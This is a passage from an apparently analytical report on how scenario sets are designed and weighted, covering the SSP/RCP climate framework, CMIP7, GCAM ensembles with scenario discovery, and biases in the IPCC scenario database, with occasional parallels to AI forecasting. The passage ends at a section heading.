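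Mengesha and colleagues also compared their crises with GO-Science's five worlds, which they criticise for exploring possible futures without saying what a government must be able to do. Every crisis could happen in at least two of the worlds, but the crises fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The comparison shows that the crises fall within futures the UK government already takes seriously, but it does not test whether the five worlds leave out conditions in which a crisis would be worse. For example, an attack using open models as good as the best closed ones could only take place in Open Frontier, where AI is at its least capable. To prepare for the same attack with highly capable AI, planners would have to go back to the 2023 set.

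## Climate research's designed scenarios and large model ensembles

Each of the UK government's five AI scenarios ties one level of technology to one kind of society, so a planner cannot change the society while keeping the technology the same. Climate researchers built a framework that lets them vary society and climate separately. One set of pathways describes how society could develop, another describes how the climate could change, and each study combines one from each set.

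The societal pathways are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The climate pathways are the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which give the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere year by year. The number in an RCP's name is its radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing measures how far human activity has shifted the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and gives off. RCP2.6 requires deep cuts in emissions, while RCP8.5 has very high emissions.

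Researchers developed the two sets in parallel, so climate modellers could start their simulations before the account of society was finished. In *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios*, Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues (2024) credit this approach with saving time.

### The matrix

Each scenario is a cell in a matrix with one column for each SSP and one row for each level of forcing. SSP2-4.5, for example, combines the society of SSP2 with 4.5 watts per square metre of forcing. Researchers can therefore vary either the society or the climate while holding the other fixed.

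*Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that compared exposure to climate risks across levels of warming and kinds of society. The number of people exposed to several climate risks at once roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubled again by 3°C. The kind of society could matter more than the amount of warming for people vulnerable to poverty, whose exposure was 8 to 32 times as high in SSP3, a divided world with little investment in education, as in the more prosperous SSP1.

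Such swaps are valid only if the climate depends on the total forcing and not on which society caused it. That is a good approximation for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, but it is less certain for soot, sulphur and land-use change, whose effects are partly local. O'Neill, Tebaldi and colleagues (2016) call this an open question in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6*, which sets out the scenarios for the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. If the local effects were large, each cell would need its own climate simulations. So far the differences look manageable, because climate models do not agree on what the regional effects would be.

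### Keeping a society consistent

The designers chose the five societies to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to warming, two conditions that matter to climate policy.

| Pathway | Society | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Invests in education and health and shifts to sustainable practices | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2 | Continues past trends | Medium | Medium |
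| SSP3 | Puts regional security first, with little investment in education and a fast-growing population | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4 | Becomes very unequal, both within and between countries | Easier | Harder |
| SSP5 | Invests in education and health and grows quickly on fossil fuels | Harder | Easier |

Each pathway started as a written narrative, and researchers then projected population, education, urbanisation and economic output in every country to match it. They used the education figures to project both population and output. More schooling tends to lower birth rates and raise productivity, so the two projections share a cause. Other teams worked out what each narrative implied for energy technology and land use.

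Each SSP sets population, education and income together, which prevents a user from accidentally combining, say, the schooling of SSP3 with the incomes of SSP5. But because all three change together between most of the pathways, a comparison of SSP1 with SSP3 cannot show which of them made the difference. Comparing SSP1 with SSP5 is more useful for isolating the effect of one factor, because both have healthy, educated and increasingly rich populations and differ mainly in how they use energy.

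The framework also deliberately omits one feedback loop. The SSPs contain no damage from climate change, so a drought never reduces a country's output. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) keep this rule for the seventh round because researchers who use the scenarios to estimate damage would otherwise count it twice. They accept that the scenarios are therefore plausible only if climate change is assumed to do no damage, and that this matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. An economy hit hard by climate change might not grow enough to produce the highest emissions.

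### Several models, one scenario

When several models run the same scenarios, researchers can separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Warming by 2100 | Low-emissions scenario | High-emissions scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.6°C | 3.0°C |
| Model B | 2.2°C | 4.0°C |

Higher emissions add 1.4°C in model A and 1.8°C in model B, or 1.6°C on average. Switching from A to B adds 0.6°C in the low scenario and 1.0°C in the high one. If A had run only the high scenario and B only the low one, the difference between their results would be 0.8°C, half the average effect of higher emissions.

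Two runs of the same model also give different results if they start from slightly different weather. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage each modelling group to run every scenario at least five times if it can. This matters most for the low-emissions scenarios, which are so similar that this random variation can hide the differences between them.

Six integrated assessment models first turned the SSP narratives into paths of emissions and land use. The organisers then picked one version of each scenario as its "marker", and only the markers went to the climate models, which take a lot of time and computing power to run. The climate results therefore show how climate models respond to each marker, but not how much the outcome would change with another team's version of the same scenario.

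Giving every model the same inputs can also hide differences in how the models represent feedback. In earlier rounds, the climate models all received the same carbon dioxide concentrations. But warming changes how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, and models differ on how strong this effect is. In the seventh round, most simulations start from the same emissions instead, and each model calculates the concentration. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this to widen the range of results. They also ask each group to run one scenario the old way, to measure how much the feedback adds.

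AI modellers would face the same choice. Feeding the same compute path into GATE and the AI Futures Model would make their results easier to compare, but it would also remove the link in GATE by which a richer economy leads to more chips, which is one of the main differences between the two models.

### The 2020 evaluation

The 2020 evaluation drew on a meeting of more than 300 people and a review of 1,378 analyses that used or developed the SSPs. Several of the evaluators had helped to design the framework, so it was partly a self-assessment, but the usage figures are solid evidence that researchers had adopted it. Of the studies reviewed, 715 combined a society with a level of forcing. Researchers used all five societies, but unevenly, despite the framework's balanced design. SSP2 accounted for 30% of applications, and the RCP8.5 forcing level for 29%. The imbalance later grew, and by the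 IPCC's sixth assessment, more than 90% of the scenarios with a climate assessment in its database on cutting emissions were based on SSP2, according to Meinshausen and colleagues.

The evaluators also found that none of the five societies had rich countries with little or no growth. They found too few disruptive events, such as violent conflict and unexpectedly rapid innovation (the evaluation's example is AI). A separate sustainable development project that started from SSP1 found no scenario that met all of the United Nations' development goals at once.

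Many officials and other participants also found it unrealistic that all five baselines assumed no climate policy. O'Neill and colleagues recommended adding baselines with current policies. They also wanted to update the numbers at least every five years, keep the narratives more stable, and reassess whether the highest-emissions scenario was still plausible.

### Empty cells

Some cells of the matrix have no marker because modellers could not find a solution. A solution is a path of energy and land use that reaches the target level of forcing within an integrated assessment model's constraints, such as which technologies exist, how quickly they can spread and when countries start to cooperate. Several models could reach the forcing of RCP8.5 only with the fossil-fuelled society of SSP5. None of the models could meet the two lowest targets, 1.9 and 2.6 watts, in the divided world of SSP3.

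The SSP3 result depends partly on assumptions the modellers added to the narrative about how far, and how soon, regions and industries coordinate their climate policies. Earlier comparisons had shown that only some models could reach 2.6 watts if action came late or certain technologies were scarce. A different policy assumption or a cheaper technology might therefore fill an empty cell.

The 2016 design paper by O'Neill and colleagues strictly distinguishes what a model can solve from what the world can do. Real societies may find solutions that no modeller included, and a model can find a path that voters would never accept. An empty cell is good evidence that a target would be hard to reach under the stated conditions, but much weaker evidence that nobody could reach it.

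Many studies have used the empty cells anyway. That can be reasonable if the study looks only a few years ahead or uses only an SSP's population figures. Otherwise, the researcher should explain how such a world could come about. The 2020 evaluators suggested developing indicators of how consistent each combination is, which would be more informative than a blank. For AI scenarios, the label should also distinguish combinations that have no solution from those where the program failed to find one, which can happen with GATE at extreme settings.

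### The next round of climate scenarios

The seventh round has seven scenarios, which take their names from their emissions:

- **High** assumes that governments roll back climate policy, and **High-to-Low** follows almost the same path before cutting emissions to net zero by 2100.
- **Medium** extends current policies, and **Medium-to-Low** adds stronger action after a delay.
- **Low** is likely to keep warming below 2°C. **Very Low** stays as close to 1.5°C as the designers consider plausible. **Low-to-Negative** overshoots 1.5°C by more and then removes greenhouse gases from the air to bring temperatures back down.

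The CMIP7 scenarios cover a narrower range of emissions than the previous set. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the high emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. At the low end, many older pathways assumed cuts in the 2020s that did not happen. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), notes that warming no longer stays below 1.5°C in the lowest scenario and could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the highest, because the climate's response to emissions remains uncertain.

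The new scenarios have no assigned probabilities, but the designers expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They asked for the High scenario to be "as high as plausible" and the Very Low one to be at the low end of what is plausible. Users can easily forget that the extremes are less likely. Meinshausen and colleagues describe how people mistook the old worst case for business as usual, partly because it was in the core set.

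The designers also tried to make the scenarios less out of date by the time they were used. In the sixth round, five years passed between the emissions modelling and the last climate simulations, so part of the projected period had already passed. The new emissions paths match historical data up to 2023, and modellers planned to begin the climate simulations in spring 2026. Even that delay would be long for AI, where forecasters revised their dates three times in 2026.

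### Thousands of runs instead of five narratives

Experts who write scenario narratives can overlook an important driver. The alternative is to run a model thousands of times with different inputs and look for scenarios in the results. Researchers have done this with the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), an integrated assessment model that links energy, water, land and the economy in 32 regions.

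Snyder, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *Uncertainty exploration with GCAM*, describe a 2023 study by Woodard and colleagues of what leads the world to adopt a lot of wind and solar power. Experts identified 12 drivers. The researchers set each one to a high or a low value and ran every combination, which took 2^12 = 4,096 runs. They searched the results and found four distinct combinations of conditions that led to high wind and solar use worldwide. Each had different consequences for other sectors and regions, so a planner who looked only at the amount of wind and solar power would miss these differences.

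A similar study, *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence-Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios*, used 33,750 GCAM runs. It kept the SSPs' two axes, the difficulty of cutting emissions and the difficulty of adapting to climate change, but searched the runs for important scenarios instead of writing them in advance. JGCRI's *Experimental Design*, a guide from the institute behind GCAM, requires only that the runs in such an ensemble explore the uncertainties that matter to the question, and it sets no minimum number of runs.

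Running every combination makes the drivers' effects easy to separate because no two drivers are correlated across the runs. In the wind and solar study, each pairing of two drivers' values appears in exactly 1,024 runs. But this design leaves out the links that the SSP narratives are meant to preserve. If cheap solar panels and cheap batteries usually arrive together, the half of the ensemble with only one of them describes unusual worlds. GCAM's equations link prices and energy use within each run, but they do not ensure that the chosen inputs are likely to occur together.

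### Finding the conditions behind an outcome

This kind of search is called scenario discovery. *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) traces it to 2010 work by Bryant and Lempert. The analyst runs the model many times, defines an outcome of interest, such as wind and solar supplying more than half of electricity, and marks each run as a hit if it produces that outcome and a miss if it doesn't. An algorithm then looks for simple conditions on the inputs that many hits and few misses meet.

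A common algorithm is the patient rule induction method. It starts with a box around all the runs, where each side of the box is the range of one input. It trims the box along one input at a time, removing parts with few hits, and two measures guide the choice:

coverage = hits inside the box / all hits

density = hits inside the box / all runs inside the box

The table shows an invented search through 4,096 runs, of which 512 are hits. Every input has only two values, so each new condition halves the box.

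| Conditions | Runs in the box | Hits in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 512 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Cheap wind and solar | 2,048 | 480 | 94% | 23% |
| Also cheap batteries | 1,024 | 420 | 82% | 41% |
| Also strict climate policy | 512 | 330 | 64% | 64% |
| Also expensive nuclear power | 256 | 215 | 42% | 84% |

Coverage falls as density rises, so the best place to stop depends on the purpose. Someone designing a subsidy might want the last box, whose conditions nearly always produce the outcome. Someone looking for warning signs of a dangerous outcome would prefer an earlier box, which misses fewer cases but gives more false alarms. Analysts also try to restrict as few inputs as possible, because a scenario with nine conditions is hard to explain.

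The three-condition box leaves out 182 hits. The analyst can set aside the runs inside the box and search the rest, which may reveal another route to the same outcome. Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016), in *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, similarly used scenario discovery on a database to find different groups of scenarios that share an outcome.

The design gave every combination of the other nine inputs equal weight, regardless of how likely each one was, so a density of 64% is not a probability.

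The conditions can be informative even without probabilities. Wessel and colleagues later used a large ensemble to study countries' emissions pledges. According to a summary by PNNL (2025), an American national laboratory, they found that the global scale of carbon dioxide removal determines how much the energy system can continue to emit, while the best mix of removal methods differs between regions.

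### Filling the gaps

Even thousands of runs can leave large gaps. One way to find them is to measure the distance between runs. If a_k and b_k are the values of input k in runs a and b, then

distance = √( Σ ((a_k − b_k) / range of input k)² )

Dividing by the range stops an input from dominating just because of its units. The analyst then looks for the possible run that is farthest from its nearest existing run.

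In the wind and solar study, that run has every driver at its middle value. Two runs that differ in a single driver are a distance of 1 apart, but the middle run is √(12 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.73 from each of the ensemble's 4,096 runs. The ensemble includes every combination of extreme values but no moderate combinations. Adding a middle value for each driver and running all the combinations would take 3^12, or 531,441, runs.

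Snyder and colleagues reduce the number of GCAM runs needed by using an emulator, a fast statistical model that learns to reproduce the results of a slow one. They trained emulators on the high–low runs, on random points inside the range and on a mixture of the two, and tested each on all three kinds of data. The mixture worked best, and about 800 runs were enough instead of about 4,000. They report that the emulator also responds to input changes in the same way as GCAM, so it can show where results change quickly and extra runs are most useful. These findings are encouraging but preliminary, because they come from a short presentation.

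The designers of the sixth climate round looked at gaps between outcomes, because a gap in the inputs matters only if it changes the results. Research had suggested that two scenarios must differ by at least 0.3°C in global temperature, very roughly 0.75 watts of forcing, before local temperatures differ significantly over more than half of the land. The four existing RCPs were at 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts, so the designers added "gap scenarios" at 3.4 and 7.0 watts and one below 2.6. They also added a path that overshoots 3.4 watts and then returns to it, because scenarios with the same forcing in 2100 can reach it in different ways.

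An analyst should also check whether a sparse region is plausible before adding runs there. When drivers depend on one another, some regions are empty because the combination of values makes little sense, and the distance formula does not distinguish these from regions the design missed.

Random samples often miss rare outcomes, so Snyder and colleagues propose searching for extreme cases with the emulator, which can evaluate a huge number of combinations, and then confirming the interesting ones with a small set of targeted GCAM runs. The confirmation is essential because an emulator can be wrong about conditions absent from its training data. Van Vuuren and colleagues have a similar concern about emulators of climate models. They expect these emulators to help fill gaps between scenarios, but consider them unproven for paths on which warming peaks and then declines, because few such simulations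 exist to train them on.

### Choosing a few scenarios from thousands

Nobody can plan for 4,096 scenarios, and there are nearly 10 quadrillion ways to choose five of them. A simple method is to pick one scenario, then the scenario farthest from it, and then repeatedly add the one whose nearest already-chosen neighbour is farthest away.

Suppose each run has two results, economic output and warming, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Five runs score (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.9, 0.9), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0, 0), the method picks (1, 1), then (0, 1), then (0.5, 0.5). It leaves (0.9, 0.9) until last because that run nearly duplicates (1, 1). The method tends to pick extreme runs, which suits a stress test, but it will also pick a run that is extreme only because of a modelling error.

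Grouping similar runs and taking a typical one from each group avoids this, although a rare but important run can disappear into a larger group. Steinmann and colleagues group runs by how several results change over time. Many earlier studies used only the final value, which cannot separate steady growth from a boom and a crash that end at the same level. Steinmann and colleagues then look for the input conditions behind each group. They also evaluate how distinct the resulting scenarios are, because the groups may not differ in ways that people find meaningful. If two groups come from largely the same conditions, for example, a planner cannot tell in advance which to expect. They demonstrate the method on a simulated protest movement that does not represent any real one, so the example shows how the method works more than how well it would serve a government.

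The *Polyscene* program of Abdelwahed and colleagues builds a diverse set of scenarios directly. It treats two stories as different only if the drivers end in different states, so stories that lead to the same wars in a different order count as one. It also ignores likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage. In its first test, the program produced eight war scenarios, which included the three wars that later broke out. In a second test on four shipping routes, it produced three outcomes for each route, such as a closure, a diversion of ships, or both.

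The sets were small mainly because the limit of five events per story excluded most combinations. A higher limit could produce far more scenarios, and the program has no rule for choosing which to drop. It also doesn't measure how much scenarios differ, so it treats a future with one war as no closer to peace than a future with three. A planner who can use only four of the eight scenarios would still need a distance measure, or a judgement about which differences matter, to choose them.

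## The IPCC scenario database and its uneven coverage

The IPCC's scenario database also holds far more scenarios than anyone can plan for, but nobody designed it as a whole. Modelling teams submit scenarios they have already published, and the IPCC's authors summarise the collection with statistics such as the median year in which emissions reach net zero. Governments, companies and banks use these figures to set or judge climate targets. If a few teams supply most of the scenarios, the figures may depend more on those teams' models than on the target.

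### How the IPCC assembles it

For a special report in 2000, the IPCC commissioned 40 scenarios from modellers, covering a wide range of emissions. According to *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026), critics at a 2005 workshop saw a potential conflict of interest in the IPCC both creating and assessing scenarios. The IPCC then decided to stop commissioning scenarios and assess only those that teams submitted voluntarily. The lack of a sampling plan is therefore deliberate, because it saves the IPCC from choosing which futures deserve study.

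For the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2014, an open call brought in 1,184 scenarios from 31 models, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the database. Each scenario had to come from the peer-reviewed literature, run to at least 2030 and report a minimum set of variables with some documentation. Its model had to represent the full energy system. Teams entered their results in a standard template.

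The sixth assessment, published in 2021–2023, had a larger scenario collection and more stages. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, Nicholls and colleagues, 2022) and *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) give the numbers.

| Stage | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Submitted, global and regional | 3,131 |
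| Submitted, global only | 2,304 |
| Passed vetting | 1,686 |
| Also had enough emissions data to estimate warming | 1,202 |
| Limit warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot | 97 |

The IPCC used 1,202 scenarios for its main findings, only about half of the global scenarios. A database total therefore means little unless the user says which stage it refers to. For the fifth assessment, for example, Kikstra and colleagues count 915 scenarios available for assessing ways to cut emissions, not 1,184.

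Vetting compares a scenario's figures for recent years with real data. The supplement to *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the criteria. For example, total carbon dioxide emissions in 2019 had to be within 40% of the observed figure, and solar and wind power in 2020 within 50%. One scenario could start with three times as much solar and wind power as another, and both would pass. These checks catch gross errors, but a scenario can match the 2020 data and still be implausible by 2050.

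The IPCC's authors then made the remaining scenarios comparable. They adjusted each one to start from the same historical emissions and filled in missing gases with typical values from the wider literature. They then estimated the warming each scenario would cause using simple climate models, called emulators. Full climate models were too slow, because the authors had three weeks between the deadline for publishing scenarios and the deadline for their final draft.

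The climate emulator strongly affects which scenarios count as 1.5°C scenarios. The 97 in the table were classified using the emulator MAGICC. Kikstra and colleagues find 203 when they use another emulator, FaIR. A statistic for "1.5°C scenarios" therefore depends on the emulator as well as on the teams that submitted the scenarios.

### Where the unevenness comes from

Some modelling groups publish and submit more than others, and four models produced two-thirds of the 1,202 scenarios. A team can add many entries with little effort by changing one assumption and running its model again. For example, five of the scenarios that briefly exceed 1.5°C by a larger margin are versions of one scenario from the MESSAGE model, with limits on total carbon emissions that rise in steps of 50 billion tonnes.

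Large projects have a similar effect. One of them, ENGAGE, accounts for almost half of the 1,202 scenarios. Its teams studied, among other things, what it would cost to meet strict targets without overshooting them. Anyone who takes a median from the database gives that question extra weight, even if they are studying a different one.

SSP2, which assumes that past trends continue, dominates the database. Many modellers probably consider it the most plausible pathway, but Nappo also points to a selection effect. Models can reach low temperatures more easily in SSP2 than in the divided world of SSP3 or the fossil-fuelled world of SSP5, and when a run finds no solution, there is no scenario to submit. The middle half of the scenarios therefore cluster around a world population of just over 9 billion in 2100, well below the United Nations' 2019 median projection of nearly 11 billion.

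The database's entry rules reduce variety further. Teams submitted scenarios from more than 50 models, but only 13 of the models had any scenarios that passed vetting and included enough data for a temperature estimate. Teams that use other kinds of model can submit scenarios, but have to work harder to supply all the variables that integrated assessment models produce routinely.

A database of AI scenarios could easily be more uneven than the IPCC's. One GATE user could submit 1,000 runs, while *AI 2027* would count as one scenario, or two if each ending had its own entry.

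### Ten invented net-zero dates

Suppose a database holds ten scenarios. Six come from model A and reach net zero in 2050, two come from model B and reach it in 2060, and two come from model C and reach it in 2070.

The median is 2050 if every scenario counts equally, because more than half of the scenarios have that date. If every model counts equally, each of the three models contributes one date, and the median is 2060. Only the weighting differs between the two calculations. If A's team had submitted two scenarios instead of six, the first method would also have given 2060.

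Giving each model equal weight is not always right, though it seems fairer. If model A's six scenarios tested six very different policies and all arrived at 2050, their agreement would be useful evidence, and counting them once would discard it. Counting them six times would be double counting if they differed only in some minor setting. The dates alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

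### How much one model changes the IPCC's figures

*Influence of individual models and studies* measures this effect in the real database. Sognnaes and Peters took 27 findings from the IPCC's summary for policymakers, removed one model or study at a time, and recalculated each median. CICERO, the Norwegian climate research centre where both work, summarises the results in *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*.

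The largest effects mostly come from REMIND, which produced 41 of the 97 scenarios in the 1.5°C group. The table shows medians for the 1.5°C group, with cuts relative to 2019.

| Finding | Every scenario equal | REMIND removed | Every model equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 | 43% | 50% | 45% |
| Cut in coal use by 2050 | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| Cut in gas use by 2050 | 43% | 29% | 33% |
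| Year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions | 2098 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

The widely recognised target of cutting emissions 43% by 2030 is in the plan governments agreed at the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. The figure would be higher without scenarios from the REMIND model, because emissions in those scenarios fall more slowly at first and faster later. REMIND's scenarios also include less coal and more oil than those from most other models. Removing them changes the median cut in coal use by about as much as switching from a 1.5°C target to a 2°C one.

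Some figures are more stable. The median year of net-zero emissions for carbon dioxide alone is 2052. Removing REMIND leaves it unchanged, and removing ENGAGE moves it by only a year. REMIND and MESSAGE, the two largest suppliers, both have results close to that median, so removing either makes little difference. A model's influence depends on where its results lie as well as on how many it has.

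The median net-zero date for all greenhouse gases, 2098, is fragile because only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero by 2100. The median is the 49th scenario, the second-last of those 50, so removing just four of them would push it past 2100. The 2098 figure mostly reflects the roughly half of scenarios that don't reach net zero this century, rather than agreement among modellers on a date. Many of those scenarios come from ENGAGE, which designed them that way. Without ENGAGE, the median is 2084.

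Comparisons between groups of scenarios can also mislead. REMIND dominates the scenarios with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, and MESSAGE dominates those with a high overshoot. A difference between the two groups' medians may therefore partly reflect differences between the models.

Equal weighting does not resolve the uneven coverage, because the results depend on what is weighted equally. The median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions is 2098 if each scenario has equal weight, 2085 if each study does, and after 2100 if each model does. Sognnaes and Peters point out that pollsters can correct an unbalanced sample because they know the make-up of the population it should match, but nobody knows the corresponding population of scenarios. It could be every published scenario, or every plausible one, including those that nobody has modelled.

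### The 2026 weighting framework

Beath and colleagues offer a more flexible method. They replace the choice between keeping and dropping a scenario with a weight:

weight = R × Q / D

R is the scenario's relevance to the question and Q is its quality, both between 0 and 1. D measures how much the scenario repeats others, and is at least 1. A fully relevant scenario with a quality of 0.8 and a D of 4 gets a weight of 0.2.

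**Relevance.** R can be 1 for scenarios that meet a condition and 0 for the rest, or it can fall gradually. If m is the scenario's value on some measure and T is the threshold,

R = 1 if m is within T, otherwise exp(−(α(m − T)/T)^β)

The analyst picks α and β. With a threshold of 1.5°C, α = 10 and β = 2, a scenario that reaches 1.6°C gets an R of 0.64, and one that reaches 1.8°C gets 0.02. A gradual score like this is more sensible than a sharp cut-off when two emulators disagree about whether a scenario crosses the threshold. But Beath and colleagues used the IPCC's sharp categories for their main results.

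**Quality.** For each vetting criterion, they measure the distance d between the scenario and the real data, divide it by the spread of the middle half of the scenarios, and calculate

w = exp(−(d / spread)²)

A perfect match scores 1, and a scenario that is off by the whole spread scores 0.37. The general formula for Q multiplies these scores, but the formula for the IPCC application adds them. If a scenario scores 1 on seven criteria and 0.01 on an eighth, multiplying gives it 1% of the weight of a perfect scenario, while adding gives it 88%. A sum can also exceed 1, the framework's upper limit for Q, although dividing by the number of criteria would fix that.

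**Diversity.** D compares each scenario with every other one, on several variables:

D = 1 + Σ b_n × exp(−(S_n / σ_n)²), summed over all variables n and all other scenarios

S_n is the typical difference between the two scenarios' paths for variable n. The weights b_n add up to 1. The radius σ_n sets how close two scenarios must be to count as similar. An exact duplicate adds 1 to D, so two identical scenarios with no other neighbours each get half the weight.

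The analysis began with 15 variables, including emissions, energy sources, the carbon price and economic output. Many of these are correlated. Carbon dioxide emissions and coal use, for example, have a correlation of 0.80, so including both would count similar information twice. Beath and colleagues grouped the correlated variables and kept eight, weighted equally. They based the radius on how much results differ when separate models run the same combination of society and forcing.

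The radius can determine the answer, as the ten invented scenarios show. Their only variable is the net-zero date, and all have full relevance and quality.

| Radius | Share of A's six scenarios | Share of B's two | Share of C's two | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2050 |
| 5 years | 34% | 32% | 34% | 2060 |
| 20 years | 55% | 19% | 26% | 2050 |

With a radius of five years, only scenarios with the same date count as near-duplicates, and each model gets almost equal weight. With a radius of 20 years, B's scenarios also count as similar to both A's and C's, so they lose weight and A's scenarios again have more than half the total.

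The formula also treats independent agreement as repetition. If six separate teams had each found 2050, it would have reduced their weights exactly as it reduces A's. Beath and colleagues acknowledge that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant.

### What the weights changed

Diversity weighting moved the median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions for the 1.5°C group from 2098 to 2088. Among the 50 scenarios that reach net zero this century, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068. The ten-year shift therefore comes mostly from the instability of the whole group's median, and the three-year shift better shows how much the weights changed the mix of dates. For carbon dioxide alone, the median net-zero date moved by less than a year.

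Some other variables changed more. The median amount of carbon captured and stored in 2070 in 1.5°C scenarios rose by 13%. Further tests combined four choices of variables with five sets of radii. The median date for greenhouse gases came earlier in every case, but the change in gas use depended on the settings.

Those tests all used the same general method. Giving each model equal weight instead moves the date later, past 2100, even though both methods reduce REMIND's influence. The claim that the IPCC's date is too late therefore depends on the decision to use the diversity formula, though not on the formula's settings.

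Beath and colleagues also checked how much the results depend on any one model. They removed each of ten model groups in turn and recalculated the statistics, then did the same for 25 projects. The invented case shows the procedure. When there are two middle dates, the table uses their midpoint.

| Removed | Median, every scenario equal | Median, every model equal |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2065 | 2065 |
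| Model B | 2050 | 2060 |
| Model C | 2050 | 2055 |

The results span 15 years when scenarios are weighted equally and ten years when models are, so weighting models equally makes this median somewhat more stable. In the IPCC data, weighting made the earliest dates for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions less sensitive to the removal of a model or project, but it made the median more sensitive. This is another reason not to put much trust in 2088.

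The weights modestly improved the balance among models, reducing concentration by 8–9% on an index that sums the squares of their shares. But improving balance on one dimension can worsen it on another. According to the supplement, the mix of climate policies became less even under almost every setting.

An analyst could also misuse the method's flexibility by trying many sets of weights and publishing the one that suits a preferred story. If modellers knew that unusual scenarios would get more weight, some might produce them for that reason. Beath and colleagues therefore want analysts to report and justify every choice.

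Weighting cannot represent a future that nobody submitted. In the invented case, every weighting gives a median between 2050 and 2070. If the true range extends to 2090, the weighted result will be just as wrong as the unweighted one, and more people may believe it because it has been corrected.

### How to diagnose the gaps

An analyst can find gaps in the database only by comparing it with something outside it. One way is to list the drivers that matter, give each a few states, and count the scenarios in every combination. In the matrix of societies and forcing levels, the excess of SSP2 scenarios is obvious. For population alone, the analyst can compare the database with the UN's projection.

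The right grid depends on the question. Guivarch and colleagues define bias as a departure from the distribution of scenarios that the analyst wants for a particular study. An analyst comparing the cost of different temperature targets needs similar numbers of scenarios for each target, while one studying coal needs scenarios with a variety of energy systems.

A full grid will also include combinations that make little sense. Cross-impact balance analysis can help identify them. Guivarch and colleagues describe a later study that applied this method to the IPCC's commissioned scenarios from 2000. The study found that the four storylines the IPCC highlighted varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented some highly consistent combinations relevant to policy. The set was designed to cover emissions paths, but this did not guarantee good coverage of the conditions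 behind them.

An empty cell can have several causes even when the combination is plausible, and each cause calls for a different response. Suppose an AI database covers fast and slow growth in compute and algorithms, and its managers ask teams to report every run they attempt. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Compute and algorithms | Runs attempted | Runs solved | Submitted | Accepted |
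|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compute, fast algorithms | 60 | 58 | 50 | 45 |
| Fast compute, slow algorithms | 20 | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Slow compute, fast algorithms | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow compute, slow algorithms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three gaps look identical to a user who sees only the last column. For fast compute with slow algorithms, the managers should check their entry rules. A rule that every scenario must continue recent gains in efficiency, for example, would exclude this future by definition. For slow compute with fast algorithms, they should find out why the models failed. The equations may treat researchers and compute as strict complements, or the program may not have converged. Nobody has tried the combination in which both are slow, so the database provides no evidence about whether it could happen, and new runs are the natural remedy.

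The IPCC's records allow part of this diagnosis. Vetting removed 618 of the 2,304 global scenarios, and another 484 lacked the data for a temperature estimate. The IPCC has also explained some individual exclusions. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C left 13 scenarios from one group out of the emissions statistics because their emissions hardly varied and would have distorted the results, but used them elsewhere. Runs that found no solution are harder to trace because the database has no pathway for them. A future for which no model found a solution can therefore look the same as one that nobody considered.

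A list of driver combinations will not show which places or kinds of model are missing, so these need separate checks. According to CICERO, most of the models come from European institutions, with the United States next. In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) find that a small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate research with integrated assessment models. They suggest that climate negotiators may have missed solutions from other perspectives as a result. The risk is plausible, although a list of authors cannot show which solutions are missing.

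The IPCC also collected about 500 national scenarios, but they are sparse for low-income regions, which often lack the data and the models. Nappo uses Brazil to show what can be missed when global and national models aren't linked. Global models produce much the same recommended energy mix for Brazil as for many other regions, and take little account of its long-established sugarcane and biofuel industries. A model with more detail on Brazil includes these industries, but leaves out ways of cutting costs that depend on what other countries do. Solving this would require connecting the two kinds of model, because adding more scenarios of either kind would leave the same gaps.

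Some economists complain that nearly all the scenarios assume conventional economic growth. Nappo separates this problem from the way the IPCC collects scenarios, because an open call cannot bring in scenarios from models that nobody has built, and building them takes money and experts. By contrast, the shortage of SSP3 and SSP5 scenarios is partly a failure of coordination, because existing models could run many more of them.

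### What a collected set can support

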